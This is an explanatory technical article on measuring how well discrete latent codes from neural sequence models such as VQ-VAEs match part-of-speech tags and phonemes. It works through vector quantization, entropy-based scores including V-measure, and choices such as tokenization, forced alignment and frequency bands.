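# Testing whether discrete latent codes in neural sequence models match linguistic categories

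## Discrete codes and linguistic categories

A discrete latent code is a symbol from a small fixed inventory that a neural network assigns to a piece of its input, such as one word of a sentence or a few hundredths of a second of speech. "Latent" means that the symbols are internal to the network, so no person supplies them, and they have numbers instead of names. In a network with 64 codes, for example, code 12 might appear mostly on verbs, which raises the question of whether the codes as a whole match categories that linguists already use, such as parts of speech or phonemes. Researchers usually test this by treating the codes as a clustering of the words or sounds and comparing that clustering with human-labelled data.

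Neural sequence models take in a series of items in order. In text the items are tokens, which are single occurrences of words or of subwords (pieces of words that the model treats as units). In speech they are short slices of sound. The model first turns each item into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Successive layers then recompute the vector at each position, usually also drawing on neighbouring positions, until the last layer produces an output, such as the next word, a translation or a rebuilt sound wave. The vectors in between are the model's hidden representations. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers in small steps that lower a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. A gradient determines the direction of each step, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes it from the output back towards the input.

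Hidden representations are continuous. Two occurrences of the same word can get slightly different vectors, and nothing marks where one kind of word ends and another begins. *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with linguistics, whose representations are typically symbolic. A discrete bottleneck brings the two closer by limiting what passes through one point in the network to one of K symbols. This greatly compresses the representation. A vector of 512 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 16,384 bits to store, while a choice among 64 codes takes 6, by the method of calculation in *Discrete Latent Variable Representations for Low-Resource Text Classification* (Jin, Wiseman and colleagues, 2020).

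### Vector quantization

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the most common discrete bottleneck in a model called the VQ-VAE. An encoder turns the input into vectors. Vector quantization then replaces each of these with the nearest vector, by Euclidean distance, in a codebook, which is a learned table with one vector for each code. A decoder rebuilds the input from the replacement vectors.

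Suppose a toy codebook has three two-dimensional vectors, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and the encoder outputs (3, 1) for some token. The squared distances from this output to the three entries are 10, 2 and 13, so the model selects the second entry and the decoder receives (4, 0) instead of (3, 1). The token's code is the index of the selected entry, 2, and a sentence of ten tokens becomes a sequence of ten such integers. Researchers later compare these integers with linguistic labels.

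Choosing the nearest codebook entry provides no useful gradient for training, because a tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the choice unchanged and occasionally switches it to another entry. Van den Oord and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output during the backward pass, as if the lookup had not happened. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the resulting gradients are biased but work anyway. They can push an encoder vector across the boundary between two codebook entries, so that the token gets a different code on the next pass.

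The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, which therefore needs a training signal of its own. The full loss has three terms:

L = reconstruction loss + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's vector, e is the codebook vector nearest to it, and sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The middle term moves the codebook vector towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the codebook vector; without it, the encoder's outputs could grow faster than the codebook vectors adjust. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and saw little difference between 0.1 and 2.0.

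Many later models drop the middle term and update the codebook by a moving average instead. For each code the algorithm keeps a running count N of the tokens that chose it and a running sum m of their encoder vectors. After each batch of training data, in which n tokens chose the code, it sets

N ← γN + (1 − γ)n

m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of the n vectors)

e ← m / N

with γ just below 1, for instance 0.99. Suppose, with γ at 0.9 to make the movement visible, that the entry (4, 0) has N = 10 and m = (40, 0), and that two tokens, both with the vector (3, 2), now choose it. The count becomes 9.2, the sum becomes (36.6, 0.4), and the entry moves to about (3.98, 0.04), a short way towards the newcomers.

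Looking up codes and updating the codebook with a moving average is nearly k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, which alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the mean of its points. Roy, Vaswani and colleagues (2018), in *Theory and Experiments on Vector Quantized Autoencoders*, showed that the codebook lookup is the assignment step and that the moving-average update converges to the averaging step. K-means overwrites the old centre, whereas the moving average blends old and new. *RepCodec* (2023), a paper on turning speech into discrete units, explains that blending is useful because the sudden jumps of k-means can destabilise an encoder that is training at the same time. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) proves that the moving average is equivalent to the original codebook loss with a separate learning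 rate for each code, so a bad starting codebook and an encoder whose outputs keep shifting remain problems.

A code stands for a region of vector space. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) states that each codebook vector should "summarize a cluster of encoder outputs". Whether one code collects verbs depends on whether the encoder has put verbs near each other and away from everything else.

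### Other unlabelled units

Codebooks appear in many architectures. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) places one between the encoder and decoder of the language model T5, and *Non-Autoregressive Translation by Learning Target Categorical Codes* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assigns one of 64 codes to each target-language subword in a translation model. The unit that receives a code also varies. One model by Jin and colleagues reduces a ten-word sentence to four integers, while another version gives each word its own pair of integers. Only codes for words or subwords can be compared directly with word classes.

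Some methods also produce codes without a nearest-vector lookup. Jin and colleagues trained encoders that output a probability for each code and then either sampled one or took the most probable. Hidden Markov models, an older family, assume that each word comes from an unseen state and that each state depends on the one before it. In *Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models*, Tran, Bisk and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to compute how likely each state is to produce each word and how likely each state is to follow another. They trained a model with 45 states solely to maximize the probability of the observed text, then found the most probable sequence of states for each sentence. Like codebook entries, these states are unlabelled word classes. In speech, researchers often skip the bottleneck and run ordinary k-means on the hidden representations of a trained network, using the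 cluster numbers as units.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for decomposing hidden representations, express a vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Several entries can be active on the same token, each with its own strength, so the entries do not sort tokens into separate clusters. Measures designed for clusterings apply only after an extra step, such as keeping only the strongest entry for each token.

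### The reference classes

Discrete codes are compared with reference classes, which for text are most often parts of speech. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that linguists define these classes by a word's grammatical relations to its neighbours and by its affixes, even though nouns often denote people and adjectives often denote properties. Each token gets its own tag because the same word form can belong to several classes. *Back* is an adjective in "a back seat", a noun in "the back of the building" and a verb in "back the bill". In two standard English corpora, only 14 to 15 percent of word types (distinct forms) are ambiguous in this way, but they are so common that they make up 55 to 67 percent of tokens.

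The two dominant sets of part-of-speech tags are Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* and the Penn Treebank set. The first has 17 tags meant to serve all languages: six for open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which keep gaining members; eight for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns; and three for punctuation, symbols and anything else. The Penn Treebank set is specific to English and makes finer distinctions, such as separate tags for singular and plural nouns and for six verb forms. Researchers usually give its size as 45, but Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who built the corpus, listed 48 tags: 36 for words and 12 for punctuation and currency signs.

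The larger Penn tagset omits some distinctions that the smaller universal set makes. Penn uses a single tag, IN, for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, while the universal set separates them. Penn also gives *was* the same tag as *sang*, while the universal set separates auxiliary verbs from main verbs. Marcus and colleagues merged such categories on purpose, because a user could recover the distinction from the word itself or from the parse tree. Other projects used more tags. The Brown Corpus, the model for the Penn set, has 87 simple tags, and the London-Lund corpus of spoken English has 197. A set of codes could therefore track a real grammatical distinction and lose credit for it because the chosen tagset omits it. Annotators also disagree about how to apply the same tags. In an early experiment by Marcus and colleagues, trained annotators differed on 7.2 percent of tokens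 when they tagged by hand, and on 4.1 percent when they corrected a machine's first attempt.

Frequency bands are a cruder kind of class. The researcher ranks words or subwords by how often they occur and divides the list into bands, choosing how many to use and where to divide them. *The* falls in the top band and *mango* far below it. Researchers use these bands, though they are not grammatical categories, because a network may well sort words by frequency, and common words tend to belong to particular parts of speech.

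Researchers usually compare discrete codes for speech with phonemes, the sound categories that distinguish words, such as the vowels in *beg* and *bag*. The number of phonemes depends on the transcription scheme; van den Oord and colleagues used 41.

### Entropy and mutual information

Comparing codes with classes requires a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and most of the measures in use rest on entropy. The entropy of the classes, H(C), is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the class of a token picked at random:

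H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of tokens in class c. Consider two short sentences, "Dogs chase the cats" and "Rain hits the roof". They contain eight tokens: four nouns, two verbs and two determiners. To find out the class of a random token one can ask "Is it a noun?", which settles the matter half the time, and otherwise "Is it a verb?". That takes one question half the time and two questions the other half, an average of 1.5, and the formula gives the same figure of 1.5 bits.

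Suppose a model assigns two codes as follows. A table like this, which counts the tokens for each pair of class and code, is called a contingency table.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Verb | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Determiner | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Conditional entropy, H(C|K), is the average uncertainty about the class that remains once the code is known. (The letter K stood above for the number of codes. In these formulas, by convention, it stands for the code of a random token.) A token with code 1 must be a noun, which leaves no uncertainty. A token with code 2 is equally likely to be a verb or a determiner, which leaves one bit. Half the tokens have each code, so H(C|K) is 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the reduction:

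I(C;K) = H(C) − H(C|K) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit

Mutual information is symmetric, so calculating it from the codes also gives 1 bit. The entropy of the codes, H(K), is 1 bit, and knowing the class reduces it to zero. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how the codes are labeled, so swapping the numbers 1 and 2 leaves it unchanged.

Mutual information changes greatly with other assignments of codes to the same eight tokens. If code 1 covers the whole first sentence and code 2 the whole second, each code holds two nouns, a verb and a determiner, and the mutual information is zero, even though the codes identify the sentence each token belongs to. If every token gets its own code, the mutual information rises to its maximum of 1.5 bits, even though the codes don't group any tokens together. Because a large number of codes inflates mutual information, researchers divide it by some combination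 of the entropies of the codes and categories, as the widely used V-measure does.

Higy and colleagues observe that the mutual information between labels and continuous vectors is generally intractable, but for discrete codes it can be estimated directly from the counts in the table.

### Why codes might match the classes, and why they might not

Codes and reference classes are two ways of dividing the same tokens into groups. The question is how much knowing a token's group in one division tells us about its group in the other, and whether that is more than we would expect if the codes were unrelated to the classes or reflected only something correlated with them, such as word frequency.

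The VQ-VAE's loss is computed from the input, the encoder's vectors and the codebook, and the hidden Markov model's from the probability of the text. Neither loss includes linguistic categories such as nouns or phonemes, so any match between codes and categories is an empirical finding about what training produced. Van den Oord and colleagues reported an early match in a model trained on speech without phoneme labels. They assigned each of its 128 codes the most likely phoneme, which labelled 49.3 percent of positions correctly, compared with 7.2 percent for a random latent space.

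There is good reason to expect discrete codes learned from text to show some match with linguistic categories, because words of one class occur in similar contexts. English nouns, for example, follow determiners and adjectives, and verbs follow nouns. A model that predicts words from their context can improve its predictions by treating words with similar contexts alike, so their vectors tend to end up close together. A nearest-vector lookup then gives many of them the same code. Parts of speech are defined by neighbours and affixes, which are both visible in raw text, so a network can find the regularities without being given the category names. For speech, the reason to expect a match is compression. A phoneme lasts across many samples of the sound wave, so encoding it takes few bits relative to how much of the wave it helps to rebuild. Van den Oord and colleagues also gave their decoder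 the speaker's identity, which reduced the need for the codes to carry that information.

Discrete codes may not match linguistic categories, because training rewards whatever helps reconstruction or prediction, and topic, spelling, word frequency or the speaker's voice may help as much as grammar does. The meaning of a code can also depend on the codes before it. Van den Oord and colleagues suggest that this may be true of their own model, and that mapping sequences of codes to phonemes might work better than their one-to-one mapping. Some designs make a full match impossible. If the encoder receives a word without its context, every occurrence of *back* gets the same code, whatever its part of speech.

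Differences in category size are a further obstacle. For the English Web Treebank, a corpus of online text, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list 43,075 noun tokens, 17 percent of the total, but only 931 interjections, a 46-fold difference. Code frequencies need not follow that pattern. The VQ-VAE assumes a uniform prior, treating all codes as equally likely in advance, and a codebook conveys the most information when the model uses its entries equally often. Squared-distance clustering also tends to place more centres where there are more points. Nouns may therefore be spread over a dozen codes, while interjections share a code with other words.

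Entropy limits how closely 64 codes can match 17 universal part-of-speech tags. If the codes are used equally often, their entropy is 6 bits. The entropy of the tags is at most log₂ 17, about 4.1 bits, and is lower in practice because some parts of speech are much more common than others. At least 1.9 of the 6 bits must therefore reflect something other than the tag, however well the model has learned English grammar.

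Training tends to spread use evenly across the codes, but it can also fail by leaving most of them unused. When Roy and colleagues let their model learn how common each code should be, the assignments seemed to collapse onto a few codes, and they went back to a uniform prior. A collapsed codebook has too few codes in use to separate 17 classes, let alone 45.

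## Extracting the codes and attaching labels

Comparing a trained model's codes with reference classes requires a contingency table. To build one, a researcher chooses labelled text or speech that the model did not train on, runs the encoder over it, records one code at each position, attaches one class to each position and counts the pairs. With T positions in all, the share that belongs in the cell for class i and code j is

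P(i, j) = (number of positions with class i and code j) / T

*HuBERT* (2021), which introduced a widely used speech network, estimates the table this way. So does *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for discovering the phonemes of twelve languages.

Choices made before the counting can raise or lower the same model's score. Two ratios show these changes. Homogeneity, I(C;K)/H(C), is the share of uncertainty about the class C that the code K removes. Completeness, I(C;K)/H(K), is the share of uncertainty about the code that the class removes.

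### Choosing and labelling the text

The text should not appear in the model's training data, because codes that fit one set of sentences may not fit others. Poli and colleagues also use different speakers in the training and test recordings, so that training on a speaker's voice cannot improve the test results.

Gold tags are the reference labels that come with an annotated corpus. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses the gold tags of GUM, an English corpus of 252,284 tokens from academic writing, news, blogs and other genres. Most text has no gold tags, so researchers often run an automatic tagger instead, and its mistakes then raise or lower the measured match between codes and categories.

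Even a few random tagging errors can sharply lower an entropy-based score such as homogeneity. Suppose that half the tokens in a text are nouns and half are verbs, and that a model's two codes separate them perfectly. With correct tags, homogeneity is 1. If a tagger swaps the tags of a random 3 percent of tokens, the uncertainty left within each code rises from 0 to 0.19 bits and homogeneity falls to 0.81. Systematic errors can instead raise the score. A tagger that guesses from word endings may tag *friendly* as an adverb, and if the codes also group words by their endings, the shared mistake counts as agreement.

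Researchers also need to decide whether to score punctuation, which is easy to cluster. It makes up 12.4 percent of the tokens that Reichart, Abend and Rappoport took from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank in *Type Level Clustering Evaluation* (2010). If codes identify the right tag for 60 percent of words and for every punctuation mark, accuracy over all tokens is 65 percent. Reichart and colleagues left punctuation in the text during training but excluded it from the scoring.

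### Recording the codes

A codebook lookup returns the code directly, but a researcher who runs k-means on a network's hidden representations must first choose a layer. Choosing the layer that scores best on the test data would inflate the reported score. Poli and colleagues chose the layer using six development languages and then also reported scores for six other languages.

Some models can produce more than one code sequence for the same sentence. In the translation model by Bao and colleagues, the codes for a target sentence come from the reference translation during training, but when the model translates, a separate component predicts them from the source sentence. On a scale where identical sequences score 100, the predicted codes scored only 38.6 against the reference codes. Part-of-speech tags of the reference translation can be matched position by position only with codes from that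 translation.

Codes that never occur in the test text leave empty columns in the table, which add nothing to the entropies and so do not change homogeneity or completeness. But a model that uses only 20 of its 64 codes can convey at most 4.3 bits per token, not 6, so a study should report the number of codes in use as well as the number available. Very rare codes cause more trouble than unused ones, because a code that occurs once must contain a single class. Poli and colleagues fixed the number of units at 256 so that no system could gain by adding codes.

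### Codes with and without context

Bao and colleagues' model looks up a subword's code from its embedding, the vector the model stores for that subword whatever sentence it appears in, so each subword type has one fixed code. Other models quantize a vector that a network computes from the whole sentence, so two occurrences of *back* can get different codes. How much context a vector can reflect also depends on its layer. In the two multilingual text models that *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) examines, the embedding layer contains no information about context except the token's position, while the twelve layers above it can use the full sentence.

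A fixed code cannot reveal more about a token's class than the word itself does. If W is the word type, then

I(C;K) ≤ I(C;W) = H(C) − H(C|W)

where H(C|W) is the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word is known. In English this ceiling is fairly high, because many ambiguous words nearly always take the same tag. Reichart and colleagues found that only about 27 percent of tokens belong to words for which no single tag covers more than 95 percent of occurrences. Of the seven part-of-speech systems that they compared, one that gives every word type a single cluster had the best result on most measures, ahead of five that tag each token in context.

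Fixed codes also reduce the amount of independent evidence in the table. The word *the* may supply tens of thousands of tokens, but they all have the same code. Random codes are a fair comparison only if they are fixed too, as in a type-level shuffle, which draws one random code per word type and uses it for all of that word's tokens.

Researchers can measure how much a model's codes depend on context by computing H(K|W), the uncertainty about the code once the word is known. It is zero when each word always gets the same code. If it is near zero in a model that reads whole sentences, the model is sorting words into almost the same groups regardless of context.

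### Words that the model splits

Part-of-speech tags apply to whole words, but many text models assign codes to subwords. Ács and colleagues found that the tokenizers of their two models split 14 and 17 percent of English words into several subwords, compared with 67 and 53 percent of Finnish words. A researcher can copy the word's tag to all of its subwords, as Bao and colleagues did, or keep only one subword per word.

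For example, a tokenizer might split *bakers* into *bak* and *ers* and *kneaded* into *kne* and *aded* in the sentence "The bakers kneaded the dough". The model might then assign code 1 to *the*, code 2 to *bak* and *dough*, code 3 to *kne*, and code 4 to *ers* and *aded*. The table below shows the counts when every piece gets its word's tag and, in parentheses, when only the leftmost piece of each word is counted.

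| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Noun | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Verb | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (0) |

With leftmost pieces, codes and tags match perfectly, so homogeneity and completeness are both 1. With copied tags, code 4 includes both a noun ending and a verb ending. Homogeneity drops to 0.82 and completeness to 0.65. Copying also changes the class proportions. Determiners fall from 40 percent of the units to 29 percent because tokenizers tend to split long and rare words, few of which are determiners.

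Keeping the leftmost piece doesn't always help. Bondielli and colleagues chose it because that is where the word's identity first becomes available to the model, but many languages mark grammar in the ending. Ács and colleagues trained small classifiers on the vector of a single piece. For the grammatical case of Finnish nouns, one of their two models reached 33.0 percent accuracy with the first piece and 90.7 percent with the last. The gap was much smaller for part-of-speech tags in most languages. These results are for continuous vectors, and a codebook might discard the information in either piece. The results still suggest scoring Finnish or Czech codes on the last piece as well as the first.

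Researchers can average a word's pieces only before quantization, since the average of code 2 and code 4 has no meaning. With k-means, they can average the pieces' vectors and then look up one code for the word. A model with a built-in codebook has already assigned a code to each piece.

A word and a piece can also overlap without either containing the other. Universal Dependencies divides *don't* into *do* and *n't*, while a tokenizer may divide it into *don* and *'t*. Bondielli and colleagues match words to pieces by character position and take the leftmost piece that overlaps the word. This rule would select *don* for both *do* and *n't*, so the verb and the negation would get the same code.

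### Frames of speech

A network such as HuBERT produces one vector for each 20-millisecond slice of audio, or frame, and each frame needs a phoneme label. Because speech has no spaces between units, researchers usually obtain the labels by forced alignment. A program looks up each word of a recording's transcript in a pronunciation dictionary, then uses an acoustic model to find the most likely start and end of every sound in the recording. Each frame gets the label of the sound at that moment. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) labelled recordings with the Montreal Forced Aligner, the most widely used forced aligner, and Poli and colleagues used alignments from it for eight of their twelve languages.

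In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) compared the program's boundaries with hand-corrected ones and found a mean error of 12.1 milliseconds on TIMIT, a corpus of read English, and 13.9 on Buckeye, a corpus of conversation. These errors are shorter than a frame, but they affect many frames because the sounds are also short. TIMIT has 216,284 sounds in 5.38 hours, or one about every 90 milliseconds, and Buckeye has about the same density. A boundary that is 12 milliseconds off mislabels 12 milliseconds of speech, so timing errors alone mislabel roughly one-seventh of the frames. Noise makes the timing errors larger. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FA-Bench*, found that the same aligner's mean error on Buckeye rose from 15.3 to 26.1 milliseconds when they degraded the audio.

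The labels can also name the wrong sound. Speakers often drop or change sounds, and in Buckeye 58.7 percent of word tokens differ from their standard pronunciation. If someone says *and* without the final consonant, the dictionary still supplies a *d*, which the aligner must fit somewhere in the recording. Chu and colleagues compared the aligners' sequences of sounds with hand transcriptions and found error rates of 26 to 36 percent on clean audio. Part of this error comes from differences in transcription conventions, because TIMIT marks the silent closure before a *b* as a separate unit. Codes that track the sounds a speaker made will score lower than they should against dictionary-based labels. Poli and colleagues call their labels "pseudo-phonemic" because the labels reflect standard pronunciations.

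Counting frames gives long sounds more weight than short ones. A 120-millisecond vowel adds six frames to the table, and a 40-millisecond *t* adds two. The alternative is to merge each run of identical codes into one unit and label it with the class it overlaps most. Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, describe the drawbacks of both methods for word-sized units. Frame counts let long words dominate the score. Maximum overlap can count a word twice if two units fall inside it, and can miss a word that never has the largest share of a unit.

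### Building frequency bands

Frequency bands require no annotation. They can contain equal numbers of word types, contain equal numbers of tokens, or cover equal ranges on a logarithmic frequency scale, in which case each band's upper limit is a fixed multiple of the previous one.

As an example, a toy text has 96 tokens and twelve word types, which occur 32, 16, 16, 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. Each method divides the word types into three bands, and the logarithmic bands cover counts of 16 to 63, 4 to 15 and 1 to 3. A hypothetical model has two codes, one for the three most common words and one for all the others.

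| Method | Types per band | Tokens per band | H(C) in bits | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal types | 4, 4, 4 | 72, 18, 6 | 1.01 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Equal tokens | 1, 2, 9 | 32, 32, 32 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic | 3, 4, 5 | 64, 24, 8 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Homogeneity ranges from 0.53 to 0.77, although every row uses the same codes and the same number of bands. The codes provide 0.92 bits of information with both equal-token and logarithmic bands, but H(C) is larger with equal tokens, so the ratio is smaller. The equal-types method also separates equally common words. Of the two words that occur eight times, one falls in the top band and the other in the middle band. Such ties affect a large part of a real vocabulary, where very many words occur only once.

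The entropies differ in real text as well. The Wall Street Journal corpus has 43,740 word types, and the 100 most common make up 43.9 percent of its tokens. Seventeen bands with equal numbers of types would hold about 2,573 types each, so the top band would include all 100 of those words, and the class entropy could be at most 3.2 bits. Seventeen bands with equal numbers of tokens would have an entropy of about 4.1 bits. Using as many bands as part-of-speech tags, as Bao and colleagues did, therefore does not make the two sets of classes equally hard to match.

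The researcher must also choose whether to rank whole words or their pieces by frequency. A rare word can consist of common pieces, so *bakers* might fall in a low-frequency band while its ending falls in a high one. Counts from the training text are less noisy than counts from a small test set, and they measure frequencies in the text that shaped the codes.

### Counting by token and by type

So far, each occurrence of a word has added one to the table. A researcher can instead count each word type once. The two counts differ greatly because a few types supply most of the tokens in some classes. Reichart and colleagues give figures for the Wall Street Journal corpus and the German corpus NEGRA.

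| Group of words | Share of types | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners, Wall Street Journal | 0.05% | 9.8% |
| Prepositions, Wall Street Journal | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| 100 most common types, Wall Street Journal | 0.2% | 43.9% |
| Articles, NEGRA | 0.04% | 12.5% |
| Coordinating conjunctions, NEGRA | 0.05% | 3% |

There are about 22 determiner types. A model that sorted only determiners and prepositions correctly would get more than a fifth of the tokens right, but only about one in 400 types. Counting by token measures how well the codes describe running text, and counting by type measures how well they organise the vocabulary.

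Token-level and type-level scores can differ widely for the same model. Two of the systems in Reichart and colleagues' comparison produced 34 clusters each and assigned every word type to a single cluster. Their token-level V-measures were close, at 0.61 and 0.59, but they scored 0.58 and 0.40 on a type-level measure that compares each word's clusters with its possible tags. The weaker system handled common words almost as well as the other system but did much worse on the rest of the vocabulary.

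Counting each type once also changes the class entropies. In the toy text, the equal-types bands then have an entropy of 1.58 bits and the equal-tokens bands 1.04 bits, nearly the reverse of the token-level figures.

### Several classes or several codes at once

Another problem with counting by type is that an ambiguous type has several tags and, with contextual codes, a type can also have several codes. Springorum, Schulte im Walde and Utt (2013) faced this problem in *Detecting Polysemy in Hard and Soft Cluster Analyses*, which clusters 47 German prepositions. About half of them have more than one sense. *Nach*, for instance, can mean "after", "to" or "according to". Their fuzzy V-measure gives each item a total mass of 1, divided equally among its classes. A cluster with one preposition of classes 1 and 2 and another of classes 1, 3 and 4 gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 in the cell for class 1.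 An item that belongs to several clusters adds its mass to the cells of each. The measure then computes entropies from these masses instead of whole counts.

If an encoder outputs a probability for each code, the researcher can divide each word's count among the codes or assign the whole count to the most probable one. For a noun with probability 0.7 for code 1 and 0.3 for code 2, the first method adds 0.7 and 0.3 to the two noun cells, and the second adds 1 to the noun cell for code 1. Suppose that all nouns have these probabilities, all verbs have the reverse, and the two classes are equally common. Whole counts then give 1 bit of mutual information between code and class, a perfect match, while divided counts give 0.12 bits. Divided counts are appropriate if the model samples its codes when it runs, since they measure how much a sampled code reveals about the class, and whole counts are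 appropriate if the decoder always receives the most probable code.

Fuzzy V-measures are not comparable with ordinary ones because Springorum and colleagues divide the conditional entropies by the joint entropy of classes and clusters, H(C,K), instead of by H(C) or H(K). The fuzzy measure can therefore be above zero even when the codes carry no information about the classes. In the eight-token example where one code covers "Dogs chase the cats" and the other covers "Rain hits the roof", the mutual information and the ordinary V-measure are both zero. The joint entropy is 2.5 bits, so the two components of the fuzzy measure are 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4 and 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, and their harmonic mean, the fuzzy V-measure, is 0.48.

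Ambiguity also lowers the highest score the measure can give. Utt, Springorum and colleagues (2014), in *Fuzzy V-Measure*, report that entropy-based scores tend to fall as ambiguity increases, even when the clustering is perfect. Suppose there are three words, the first in class 1, the second in both classes and the third in class 2, and two clusters that match the classes exactly. The second word adds half a unit to all four cells, so the table appears to contain errors, and the score is 0.55. Reichart and colleagues had rejected entropy-based measures for ambiguous types on similar grounds, because if every word belonged to every class and every cluster, the V-measure would be zero even though the two groupings were identical. Utt and colleagues proposed pairing each cluster with the class that shares the most members with it and has the fewest unshared ones, then penalising only the members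 that do not fit. With this correction, perfect clusterings of ambiguous items scored close to 1.

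## Computing homogeneity, completeness and V-measure

In *V-Measure*, Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) set two requirements for a good clustering. It must be homogeneous, meaning that every cluster contains members of only one class, and complete, meaning that all members of a class fall in the same cluster. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. Giving every token the same code makes the clustering perfectly complete, and giving every token its own code makes it perfectly homogeneous. The V-measure ("V" for validity) therefore combines a homogeneity score and a completeness score.

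### The formulas

In terms of conditional entropy, homogeneity and completeness are

h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

These are the ratios I(C;K)/H(C) and I(C;K)/H(K) in another form. The V-measure is the weighted harmonic mean of h and c:

V_β = (1 + β)hc / (βh + c)

Usually β is set to 1, and plain "V" refers to this case. The formula then becomes 2hc/(h + c), the harmonic mean of h and c, which stays close to the smaller of the two values. If h is 1 and c is 0.1, V is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

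Values of β above 1 give more weight to completeness, and values below 1 give more to homogeneity. At β = 0 the formula reduces to h, and as β grows it approaches c. The formula resembles the F-measure used in information retrieval, but the standard F-measure squares β, so the same β can give different weights in the two formulas.

Vlachos, Korhonen and Ghahramani (2009), in *Unsupervised and Constrained Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Verb Clustering*, set β to the number of clusters divided by the number of classes, because they thought V could be misleading when the two numbers differ greatly. They clustered 204 English verbs from 17 classes, and their method found 37.79 clusters on average, so β was about 2.2. With h at 0.602 and c at 0.558, the weighting lowered the score only from 0.579 to 0.571. The weighting would matter more for a model whose h and c were far apart.

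The ratios are undefined when the entropy in the denominator is zero. If the text contains only one class, H(C) is 0, and Rosenberg and Hirschberg's text sets h to 1 because no code can mix classes. If the model uses only one code, H(K) is 0, and the text sets c to 1. Their printed formulas instead use the condition H(C,K) = 0, which holds only when there is one class and one code. With one class and several codes, the printed formula for h divides zero by zero. The machine-learning library scikit-learn follows the text. Its *_supervised.py* sets h to 1 whenever H(C) is 0, c to 1 whenever H(K) is 0, and V to 0 when h and c are both 0.

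Under these rules, a codebook that has collapsed to a single code gets a completeness of 1, a homogeneity of 0 and a V of 0, so high completeness alone doesn't show that the codes match the categories. A one-word sentence, scored alone, gets 1 on all three measures. Averaging V over sentences would therefore inflate the result, so it is safer to compute V from one table for the whole text.

### A table of 100 tokens

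Suppose a model with three codes produces the following table.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| VERB | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| DET | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The totals give the two entropies:

H(C) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.7370 + 0.2 × 2.3219 = 1.4855 bits

H(K) = 0.45 × 1.1520 + 0.35 × 1.5146 + 0.2 × 2.3219 = 1.5129 bits

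The next step is to find the uncertainty about the class within each code. Code A is 40/45 nouns and 5/45 verbs, which has an entropy of 0.5033 bits. Code B is 10/35 nouns and 25/35 verbs, with an entropy of 0.8631 bits. Code C contains only determiners, so its entropy is 0. Weighting each code by its share of the tokens gives

H(C|K) = 0.45 × 0.5033 + 0.35 × 0.8631 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5286 bits

I(C;K) = 1.4855 − 0.5286 = 0.9569 bits

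and the scores follow:

h = 0.9569 / 1.4855 = 0.64

c = 0.9569 / 1.5129 = 0.63

V = 2 × 0.644 × 0.633 / (0.644 + 0.633) = 0.64

The homogeneity of 0.64 means that learning a token's code removes 64 percent of the uncertainty about its tag. More than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from code B, although it holds only 35 of the 100 tokens. The completeness of 0.63 means that learning the tag removes 63 percent of the uncertainty about the code. Some uncertainty remains because both nouns and verbs can have code A or code B. V summarises the two scores and is close to both here because they are nearly equal. Giving each code its most common tag would label 85 of the 100 tokens correctly, but none of these three scores measures that share.

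Now suppose the model has a fourth code and divides the determiners equally between two codes, C1 and C2. Both codes are pure, so H(C|K), the mutual information and h stay the same. But the choice between two equally likely codes adds 1 bit of entropy for determiners, which are 20 percent of tokens, so H(K) rises by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. Completeness falls to 0.9569/1.7129 = 0.56, and V falls to 0.60.

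The fall is the same whatever distinguishes C1 from C2. The model might have divided the determiners at random, or it might have put every *the* in C1 and every *a* in C2, a real grammatical distinction that the universal tagset does not make. Telling these cases apart requires reading the tokens in each code.

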